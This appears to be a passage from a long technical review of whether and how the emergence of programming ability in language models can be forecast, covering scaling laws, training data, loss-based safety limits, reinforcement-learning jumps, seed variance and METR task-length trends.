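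A fit that uses only one finished model can't determine A in the formula, the number of points gained per nat of reduction in pre-training loss, because the loss L is the same in every experiment. Suppose the fitted curve implies that the model is 10 points short of the onset when it has only a prompt. The loss has to fall by 0.1 nats if A is 100 points per nat, but by 0.5 nats if A is 20. Both values fit the fine-tuning results equally well, so the forecast requires models with different losses.

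The starting score of 5% is also well above zero, and more than double the 1.96% that the best model solved in the original SWE-bench paper. At least one of these models therefore had some of the ability before fine-tuning, so the experiment is closer to forecasting a rise that has already begun.

A proper check would fit the law to small models and then test it on a larger one, both with and without fine-tuning. *Swe-lego* (2026) partly does this by applying one fine-tuning recipe to two sizes of Qwen3. On SWE-bench Verified, the model with 8 billion parameters scored 42.2% and the one with 32 billion scored 52.6%. These results could test a forecast of fine-tuned scores, but they don't show at what size the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

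The method may also work less well on agent tasks than on exam questions. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may help less when a model has to combine many skills, giving language model agents as an example. The rise to 44% suggests that this isn't a serious obstacle on SWE-bench, at least for models that already have some success.

### Is there really an elbow?

The onset law can't show that abilities appear suddenly, because its formula assumes a flat line that bends sharply upwards. Fitting it to any rising curve produces a sharp bend somewhere. Snell and colleagues chose this shape because it gives the onset an exact location, and they acknowledge that earlier work found that a smooth exponential curve described scores well. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also assume a flat stretch followed by a rise, so the agreement between the two studies isn't independent evidence that the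 bend is sharp.

If the true curve is smooth, the elbow's position depends on which models are in the fit. Suppose a pass rate doubles each time the loss falls by 0.05 nats, from 0.1% at a loss of 1.5 to 25.6% at 1.1. This curve has no threshold. If the best two models have losses of 1.25 and 1.20, they score 3.2% and 6.4%, and a straight line through those scores reaches zero at 1.30. If the best two have losses of 1.15 and 1.10, the line reaches zero at 1.20. Even though the underlying curve is the same, the apparent onset has moved by 0.1 nats, which is the full tolerance for a successful forecast.

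The assumption has some support for MMLU and CommonsenseQA, where even continuous scores stayed flat and then rose. It is more doubtful for programming, where Hu and colleagues detected pass rates of around one in 100,000 that were already growing, and the largest LLaMA 2 model solved eight APPS problems before the supposed onset. On such a task, the elbow is better understood as the point where scores become easy to see on an ordinary test, which can still be useful to forecast.

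*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) gives a different explanation for the flat stretch in multiple-choice tests. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions first got worse and then improved, while performance on the easiest improved, declined and then improved again. The opposing trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score hardly moved until both groups were improving. Wu and Lo forecast the rise by fitting a separate curve to each group, extending both curves and averaging them.

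Their forecasts on three benchmarks were better than those from an ordinary S-shaped curve. However, they already knew where the rise began, because they located it by eye on the full results and then used only the models below that point. The explanation also doesn't apply to programming tests on which every model scores near zero, because a pass rate can't fall below zero, so declines on some problems can't be hiding progress on others.

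### Revealing a skill or teaching one

Fine-tuning might bring out a skill the model already has or teach it a new one, and Snell and colleagues say they don't know which. The difference matters for the forecast. If the model already has the skill, the amount of data needed to bring it out is a plausible measure of how close the model is to using it unaided. If fine-tuning teaches the skill, the amount of data measures how fast the model learns from the examples, and a larger model without those examples may never acquire it.

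Some evidence suggests that small changes to a network's weights are enough to move the onset. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that restricts how much the weights can change. In its most restricted form, the change to a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns depends on 8,192 numbers instead of about 17 million. On MMLU, this moved the onset about as far as full fine-tuning did. Two methods that leave the weights unchanged, learning a better prompt and including five worked examples instead of none, hardly moved it.

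Such a small change fits the idea that fine-tuning mostly reveals knowledge the model already has, but MMLU is a favourable case for that idea because a model may only have to learn to match its answers to letters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues support this explanation with their finding that scores rose more smoothly when models rated the text of each answer instead of choosing a letter. APPS is different because LLaMA 2 could already write short programs, and its 70-billion-parameter version solved 30.5% of HumanEval. Learning the input and output format of contest problems may explain part of the improvement on APPS, but the problems also require algorithms that the model may not have already learned.

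A score of zero can't show whether a skill is hidden or missing. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information the model absorbs during fine-tuning. They add up the model's loss on each training example just before it learns from that example, then subtract the loss the fine-tuned model would have on the same number of new examples.

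Suppose two models start with a loss of 2.2 per example and end at 0.2. One improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its loss averages about 1 above its final value, for a total excess of about 1,000 nats. The other improves steadily over only 10 examples and then stays at 0.2, for a total of about 10 nats. We would expect the second pattern if the model already had the skill. But Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can sometimes resolve a lot of uncertainty, and that learning the answer format produces an early improvement of its own. Their paper uses theory and simple examples, not code models, so it offers a way to investigate the APPS result but doesn't explain it.

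### Watching for an earlier change inside the network

Another way to forecast an absent ability is to look for something that develops before it. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small networks with identical settings but different random starting points. The ability to be forecast was continuing a repeated sequence, as in the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues. This ability depends on part of the network first learning to attend to the preceding token.

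This earlier change typically came 975 training steps before the ability, which appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. Networks that showed the change sooner also learned the ability sooner. Howe then applied the forecasting rule, without changing it, to 20 new networks, ten with a different design and ten trained on a different artificial language. In 19 of them, the ability appeared within the predicted interval.

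The signal failed in a test designed to produce false alarms. Howe created a language in which attending to the preceding token was useful in itself, and trained ten networks that had no way to learn the ability. The signal wrongly predicted the ability in all ten. Requiring an early improvement in behaviour as well removed these false alarms.

These forecasts have been tested more rigorously than the onset law, because Howe fixed the rules before training the new networks. But they predict when a given network will learn something during training, not how large a model must be to learn it. They also require researchers to know which internal change precedes the ability. For an ability as complex as solving contest problems, researchers would first have to find that change.

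## What changes when size is held fixed

The ability Howe forecast appeared in networks of fixed size. Researchers can learn how much size matters by holding it constant and varying the training data, the training method or the random starting point.

### Training data

The contrast between GPT and Codex on HumanEval is one such comparison. With 12 billion parameters, GPT scored near 0% and Codex 28.8%.

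Models with a little code in their training data fall in between. GPT-Neo needed about 30 times as many parameters as Codex for a similar score. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was trained on the same collection of text as GPT-Neo. It scored 11.6%, close to the 300-million-parameter Codex model. Differences in training data therefore changed the size needed for a given score by a factor of 20 to 30, and by far more if the comparison includes the GPT models.

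The kind of training code also matters. Chen and colleagues trained the largest Codex model further on correct, self-contained functions, which resemble HumanEval problems more than ordinary GitHub files do. Its HumanEval score rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. If the trend across Codex models continued, matching that gain through size alone would require a model six or seven times as large.

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, took this idea much further. They suspected that most public code is poor teaching material, since it often depends on other files or only sets up a configuration. They had GPT-4 rate the educational value of about 100,000 code samples and trained a classifier on the ratings, which picked out about 6 billion tokens of useful code. GPT-3.5 then wrote nearly 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of short exercises with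 solutions.

The table shows HumanEval scores for models of two sizes. The larger model with all the data is called phi-1.

| Training data | 350 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 12.2% | – |
| Filtered code | 17.7% | – |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 20.1% | 29% |
| Filtered code, textbooks and exercises | 45% | 50.6% |

Better data raised the smaller model's score by 33 points, while nearly quadrupling the number of parameters, with the best data, added less than 6. Training on the filtered code also took fewer tokens, about 75 billion in the second row compared with about 200 billion, including repeats, in the first. The gain between the two models in the last row is about 10 points per tenfold increase in parameters, much the same as for Codex. This figure is rough because it comes from only two models, but it suggests that better data raised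 scores across model sizes and that size still mattered.

Gunasekar and colleagues also describe "emergent" abilities in phi-1. After training on the exercises, the model could write a small game with the Pygame library and a window with buttons, although the exercises didn't use the libraries needed for either program. The model failed at both programs before this training, and a smaller model trained on the same data also failed. The researchers take the smaller model's failure as support for the view that the number of parameters matters for emergence. However, they chose a handful of prompts and compared the answers by eye, so the examples can't show whether the ability grew suddenly or gradually between the two sizes.

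### Whether phi-1 had practised for the test

Short exercises that ask a model to complete a Python function closely resemble HumanEval, so phi-1's score might partly reflect practice on near-copies of the test. Gunasekar and colleagues first looked for runs of 13 words that appeared in both the exercises and HumanEval. Four HumanEval problems had a match, but in each case the matching exercise was a different problem with similar wording.

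Since word matching misses reworded problems, phi-1's developers also compared the meaning and structure of the code. They removed every exercise that resembled a HumanEval problem and trained phi-1 again. This removed about 42,500 of the 879,500 exercises under a strict definition of similarity and 354,000 under a loose one. They compared the results with those of StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters. The table converts their percentages into numbers of problems solved.

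| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 without similar exercises | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict definition: 71 similar problems | 58 | 53 | 41 |
| Strict definition: 93 other problems | 25 | 30 | 27 |
| Loose definition: 116 similar problems | 69 | 61 | 53 |
| Loose definition: 48 other problems | 14 | 13 | 15 |

Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't explain phi-1's success, because the retrained model still beat StarCoder. But under the loose definition it solved only 74 problems to StarCoder's 68, a difference that another selection of 164 problems could easily erase. All of the original phi-1's lead came from problems that resembled its exercises. On the others, StarCoder did slightly better under both definitions. The similar problems may be more typical, since StarCoder also did better on them than on the others.

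A separate team, which had not seen the exercises, wrote 50 unusual new problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, though the paper calls phi-1's score significantly higher. On HumanEval, phi-1 scored 51% and StarCoder 34%. The evidence suggests that phi-1 was about as good as StarCoder. That would still be a strong result for phi-1's training data, because StarCoder had 12 times as many parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, compared with little more than 50 billion for phi-1.

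The small model also depended on larger ones. GPT-3.5, which wrote the textbooks and exercises, scored 47% on HumanEval. The experiment shows that a model with 1.3 billion parameters can program this well, but not that anyone could have trained such a model before a much larger one existed.

Newer small models can do harder work. After Swe-lego fine-tuning, the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified, so it is no longer plausible that the ability to repair real software appears only above that size.

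### Models with equal loss

Size, data and length of training all affect pre-training loss, so loss may be a better guide to ability than any one of them. Du and colleagues tested this on twelve sets of questions. They followed three models through training and trained 28 smaller ones from scratch, with 0.3 to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size and amount of training.

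On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. These eight covered trivia, reading comprehension, everyday situations and working out what a pronoun refers to, in English and Chinese. The other four were the exam collections MMLU and C-Eval, the math word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually rose. None of the twelve sets tests programming.

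The four tests share one threshold even though they are so different. Du and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of the questions explains this. They point to RACE, a reading test with a multiple-choice format similar to MMLU's, on which scores improved from the start. This counts against the idea that MMLU scores stay flat only because models have to learn to answer with letters. The evidence for the threshold is weaker than the evidence that models with equal loss score equally, because all 28 smaller models stayed near chance on the four tests and the rise appears only in the three longer training runs.

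If ability depends on loss, the model size at which an ability appears depends on the amount of training data. According to Luo and colleagues' formula for code, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 128 billion tokens has the same loss as one with 1 billion parameters trained on about 410 billion. A programming ability that appears at exactly that loss would therefore appear at 3.8 billion parameters in a model family trained on 128 billion tokens, and at 1 billion parameters in a family trained on about 410 billion.

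Du and colleagues found this pattern in models with the same training text, tokenization and network design. It may not hold when the text changes, because average loss on a mixture of text doesn't show how well a model predicts the code in it. Extra training on code is the kind of change that breaks the pattern. It let small Code Llama models solve contest problems at sizes far below the one forecast for LLaMA 2.

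### A limit based on loss

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a use for loss that relies heavily on this link. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, and base shared safety standards on it. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI may become, with safeguards before each increase, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

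The proposal is directly relevant to programming because OpenAI measures the loss on its own unpublished code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model.

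For a limit on loss to work as intended, models with equal loss should be about equally capable, and developers would need some idea of which abilities appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Such predictions have a poor record. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, as remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where on OpenAI's curve.

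Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important here is that loss measures only pre-training, so it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

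Kaplan's figures, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much can change when size is held fixed. The last column is Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 differ by more than 15 points at the same loss. They probably share a pre-trained network and therefore have the same number of parameters. Three Claude Sonnet models with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

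Du and colleagues tested models straight after pre-training, so this doesn't contradict their finding, but it shows that the finding can't be assumed to apply to finished products. The index covers many abilities, so the figures don't show how much of the difference is in programming.

The second drawback is that developers could change the number without changing the model's ability. Suppose a developer switches to tokens that are 10% longer on average. If the model predicts the text as a whole equally well, the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens, and a loss of 0.82 per token becomes 0.90. OpenAI changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for this. Each company also tests on its own private code, so scores from different companies are not comparable, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist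 Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes.

Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks of this kind contributed to some recent incidents.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov independently estimates how much ability grows without any change in loss. He analysed 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their scores on a general capability index to their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models of this type. On these figures, about half of the progress came from something other than lower loss, with a 95% range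 of 35% to 75%. The result hardly changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' unpublished models.

Kaplan also writes in his reply that improved algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capability, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available at the time, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. Kaplan doesn't separate the effects of particular improvements, and a model's number of parameters can't be inferred from total compute. But if capability can grow this much under a fixed ceiling on compute, the date at which an ability first appears is weak evidence about the size it requires.

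### Sudden gains during reinforcement learning

Some of the sharpest jumps in programming ability have occurred during reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) created a collection of programming problems called DELTA to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do at all. They mostly used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, so size was the same throughout each experiment.

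Their main test uses Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen the solutions in training. In one group of puzzles, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a certain sequence of colours. Before further training, the model solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

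In each training step, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles. The training method compares attempts at the same puzzle and makes the better ones more likely, so the model learns nothing from a puzzle if every attempt scores zero. The researchers therefore tried three ways of rewarding the model.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Only for passing every test | No progress |
| For the share of tests passed | Levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test |
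| Share of tests at first, then only for passing every test | Below 1% for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

This is a jump by any reasonable definition, and it happened in a programming task with no added parameters. Sun and colleagues call it "grokking", a term for sudden success after a long period without visible progress. They saw it again when they trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model could already solve a few of the easy problems, so they rewarded only complete solutions from the start. The pass rate stayed near zero for most of the first 200 steps and then jumped to about 70%.

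The new ability carried over to some problems outside the training set. The model solved 50% to 75% of bouncing-ball problems somewhat harder than those in training, but less than 10% of the hardest ones. It solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two skills it had learned separately. It solved almost none of the problems that required a different idea, such as finding a starting position from which the ball repeats its path exactly.

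Part of the suddenness probably comes from the training method. Each step produced 768 programs. At a pass rate of 0.01%, one program succeeds about every 13 steps, while at 1%, seven or eight succeed in every step. Each success makes further successes more likely, so learning speeds up as the pass rate rises. If the pass rate p grows at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), which is small when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed, then going from 0.01% to 1% takes about as long as going from 1% to 50%. The earlier stretch looks flat on an ordinary graph, even though the pass rate has risen a hundredfold. A plateau below 1% may therefore hide steady progress, just as a low-resolution test can hide it in small models. Sampling many thousands of programs at intervals during the plateau would show whether the pass rate was rising.

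A theoretical paper, *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), offers a related explanation. It analyses training on a mixture of short and long tasks. When the long tasks are much harder, the model's reward on them stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. The few early successes on long tasks are mostly lucky guesses and teach the model little. In this account, the ability to do long tasks develops gradually before the reward rises, because training on short tasks keeps improving the skills that long tasks need, even after scores on the short tasks have reached their maximum.

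The idea fits one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, in which they first trained the model on other kinds of Manufactoria puzzle instead of rewarding partial success. Practice on puzzles about matching colour patterns gave the model the skill it needed and led to near-complete success on the target puzzles, but practice on similarly difficult puzzles that treat the colours as binary numbers did not.

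On a harder group of Manufactoria puzzles, rewarding partial success slightly raised the share of tests passed, but the model never wrote a complete solution. This result doesn't show whether more training would eventually have produced a jump, just as a flat curve against model size doesn't show whether a larger model would.

### Whether the training teaches anything new

Other researchers doubt that reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. According to Sun and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found that models trained this way do better with one attempt per problem, but the original models do as well or better when both get many attempts. Wu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that such training can't take a model beyond what it could already produce.

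A made-up example shows how both observations can be true. Before training, a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 80 out of 100 problems and no chance on the rest. After training, it has a 95% chance on each of 60 problems and no chance on the other 40. Its expected score rises from 8% to 57% with one attempt per problem, but falls from nearly 80% to 60% with 100 attempts per problem. Training made the model more reliable but reduced the number of problems it could solve.

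If this explanation is complete, jumps during reinforcement learning should be easier to predict. Researchers could sample many programs from the original model, find the problems it sometimes solves, and expect training to improve its performance on those. Sun and colleagues offer their puzzles as a counterexample, because the original model had solved none of them in 128 attempts each.

However, 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles is only 12,800 programs. A model with an average pass rate of 0.01% would have about a 28% chance of producing no correct program in that many attempts, and Hu and colleagues needed up to 100,000 attempts to find some abilities in small models. Training that rewarded only complete solutions failed, which suggests that successes were extremely rare, but not that they were impossible. Partial rewards also gave the model information that sampling alone would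 not have provided. Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can do either, depending on how hard the problems are and how the reward is designed.

Whichever view is right, a sudden improvement during training can look like a sudden improvement with size. Suppose a model with 4 billion parameters takes 450 steps to leave the plateau and one with 2 billion takes 900. If a developer trains both for 600 steps, the larger model will solve nearly every problem and the smaller almost none. A plot of the finished models would show a threshold between 2 and 4 billion parameters, even though the smaller model only needed more training.

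### The luck of a single training run

Chance also matters. Baherwani and colleagues found that Pythia models of the same size learned a skill at different times or not at all. A network's random starting point and the order of its training data both depend on a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with hundreds of different seeds at each size. The networks were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on adding 40-digit numbers.

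At many sizes, most networks either did well or failed, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful networks mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Depending on the seed, a series of networks of increasing size could show either a sudden jump or a nearly straight rise.

In the table's invented example, a network that learns the skill scores 80%, one that doesn't learn it scores 5%, and size affects only the chance of learning it.

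| Relative size | Chance of learning the skill | Average score over many seeds | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 27.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 50% | 42.5% | 5% or 80% |
| 8 | 70% | 57.5% | 80% |
| 16 | 90% | 72.5% | 80% |

The average score rises in even steps, so no size is special. But a researcher who trains one network per size will see only scores of 5% and 80%. The series has a 57% chance of showing a single jump from the low score to the high one, which could come between any two neighbouring sizes. In most other cases, the score will go up and down. Someone who repeated the experiment with new seeds might well find the jump at a different size and conclude that the first result was wrong.

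Zhao and colleagues checked whether strict scoring had caused the split. They replaced exact match with the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, which changes continuously, and the two groups remained. So partial credit doesn't remove this kind of jump, though Schaeffer and colleagues' argument might suggest it would. The result also doesn't fully support a threshold at the size where a jump appears. Size did set a minimum, since networks with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were, but it was well below the size at which most networks succeeded.

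Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced part of each network with random numbers, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the text was exam questions, the smaller models split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The larger models all reached roughly that level. When more than 20% was exam questions, all the smaller models did too. More relevant data therefore had the same effect as greater size. The low-scoring models had mostly failed to give answers in the right format, so this experiment provides little evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

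None of these tasks involves programming, and it is unclear how much chance affects code models. The results for families such as Codex and Qwen2.5-Coder cover one model per size. Their average scores could look smooth even if the skills each model learned depended on chance, since an average over many problems can hide jumps on single ones. An affordable way to find out would be to train ten models with different seeds at each of the smallest Codex sizes and compare their pass rates on each problem.

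## The record of deployed coding agents

Deployed coding agents are language models connected to tools such as a command line and a file editor. Developers rarely publish the models' parameter counts, so outside researchers can't plot the agents' abilities against size and instead plot them against release date or a general measure of ability. Successive agents usually differ in size, data, reinforcement learning and tools all at once. Their record can therefore show whether abilities rose suddenly over time and whether anyone predicted the rise, but not whether an ability requires a certain number of parameters.

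### Task length as a measure of ability

Scores on a fixed benchmark stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with no maximum. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this human time measures a task's difficulty. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

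METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result. It paid skilled professionals to attempt them and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no reliable times and used an expert's figure instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each model then attempts every task about six times, and METR fits the curve

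log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human t minutes. A higher α means a more able model, and β measures how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is the value of t at which log₂(t) equals α/β.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve reaches 80%, was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. These two points determine the curve, with β at about 0.56, and the curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour task.

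The smooth curve averages over tasks on which the model's success rate varies widely. Among tasks that take a human 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Across 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent and had followed a simple version of METR's curve. Many individual tasks could therefore go from never solved to always solved between one release and the next. Six attempts at a task are too few to tell whether this happens, because a model with a 5% chance of success would fail all six about 74% of the time.

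### Faster growth since 2024

In METR's first dataset, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). Growth then sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at about 3.6 months by November 2026. By then, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by 10 in a year, compared with 3.3 for doubling every seven months.

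In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. At the old rate it would have reached roughly 7 hours by November 2026, and would not have reached 27 hours until around the end of 2027. The comparison is rough because the 27-hour figure comes from a different set of tasks.

This change of slope isn't a jump. If later models' curves are as steep as GPT-5's, the chance of completing a task of any given length rises from 10% to 90% over about 7.8 doublings, which take four and a half years at the old rate and a little over two years at the new one. Equal steepness is a reasonable assumption because Nguyen and Fithian found that a single β for all models predicted results better than a separate β for each on nearly every measure they tried. The faster growth is a bigger problem for prediction, because anyone who relied on the seven-month trend would have expected 27-hour tasks about a year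 too late.

Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for expecting much faster progress by August 2025, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and starting much larger training runs. GPT-5's horizon was little more than a quarter as long. He concluded that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps. This is some evidence against a threshold just beyond GPT-4's training compute, at least for average performance on METR's tasks.

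The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it later warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possibility that remained untested.

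The scale can also create an apparent jump. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon tenfold, from 3 minutes to 30, while another tenfold gain, to 5 hours, requires a much larger improvement.

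Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted their estimates of ability without converting them to minutes, the points fell almost exactly on METR's original ones. But they warn that the relationship may bend again for tasks longer than those in their data, which took people up to about 30 hours. A sudden change in the horizon at those lengths could come from the choice of tasks.

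### Reliability over many steps

Agents work through long tasks in many steps, so their errors compound much as token errors do. If an agent has the same chance q of getting each step right and can't recover from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability q^n. That probability falls to 50% at n = log(0.5) / log(q).

| Chance of getting each step right | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
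|---|---|
| 98% | 34 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Halving an agent's error rate per step doubles the length of task it can complete half the time. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to notice on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. If the error rate halved every few months, task length would grow exponentially, as METR has observed, without the model crossing any internal threshold.

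An agent that notices its mistakes gains in the same way. If it makes errors on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of them, only 0.1% of its steps cause the task to fail. It then has an even chance of completing a task of about 693 steps, instead of 69. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

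But real agents don't fail at a constant rate. The table compares GPT-5's fitted curve with the curve that a constant failure rate would produce for the same 50% horizon.

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's fitted curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |

Assuming a constant failure rate puts the 80% horizon at 44 minutes instead of 25, overstating GPT-5's reliability on short tasks and understating it on long ones. This is probably because tasks of equal length vary greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 fails some short tasks because it lacks a necessary skill, and completes some long ones because each step is easy for it.

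Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested long execution more directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models the plan and all the knowledge a task required, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Larger models completed many more steps, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step, which fits the arithmetic. But accuracy per step fell as tasks went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained earlier ones. Larger size alone didn't remove this effect, but reasoning before each answer reduced it. The simple formula therefore helps explain how small gains can add up, but it is unsafe for forecasting how long a task a particular agent can finish.

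### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasters who don't know a model's size or compute can use its general ability instead. Ruan and colleagues introduced such a method, called observational scaling laws, in 2024. They take many models' scores on many benchmarks and find the weighted combination of benchmarks that best captures the differences between models. This first principal component accounts for about 80% of the variation in scores. They treat it and two smaller components as measures of ability, and fit an S-shaped curve that converts them into a score on another benchmark. The fit can include models from many developers, so researchers don't have to train their own family of models.

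Forecasting a future system also requires a guess about how capable it will be. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to make that guess. They predicted scores from either training compute or release date, and did so directly, through the first principal component, or through Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The table shows typical errors for the best models of their time in back-tests on data from 38 models.

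| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Release date predicted better than compute in both two-stage methods, probably because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. This advantage is uncertain because few models count as the best of their time and some test periods lasted only two months. The back-tests also used only general tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, not programming benchmarks.

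In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026. They predicted 54% for models in a simple agent and 87% for the best agents. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their simple agent and 62.2% in the best public one.

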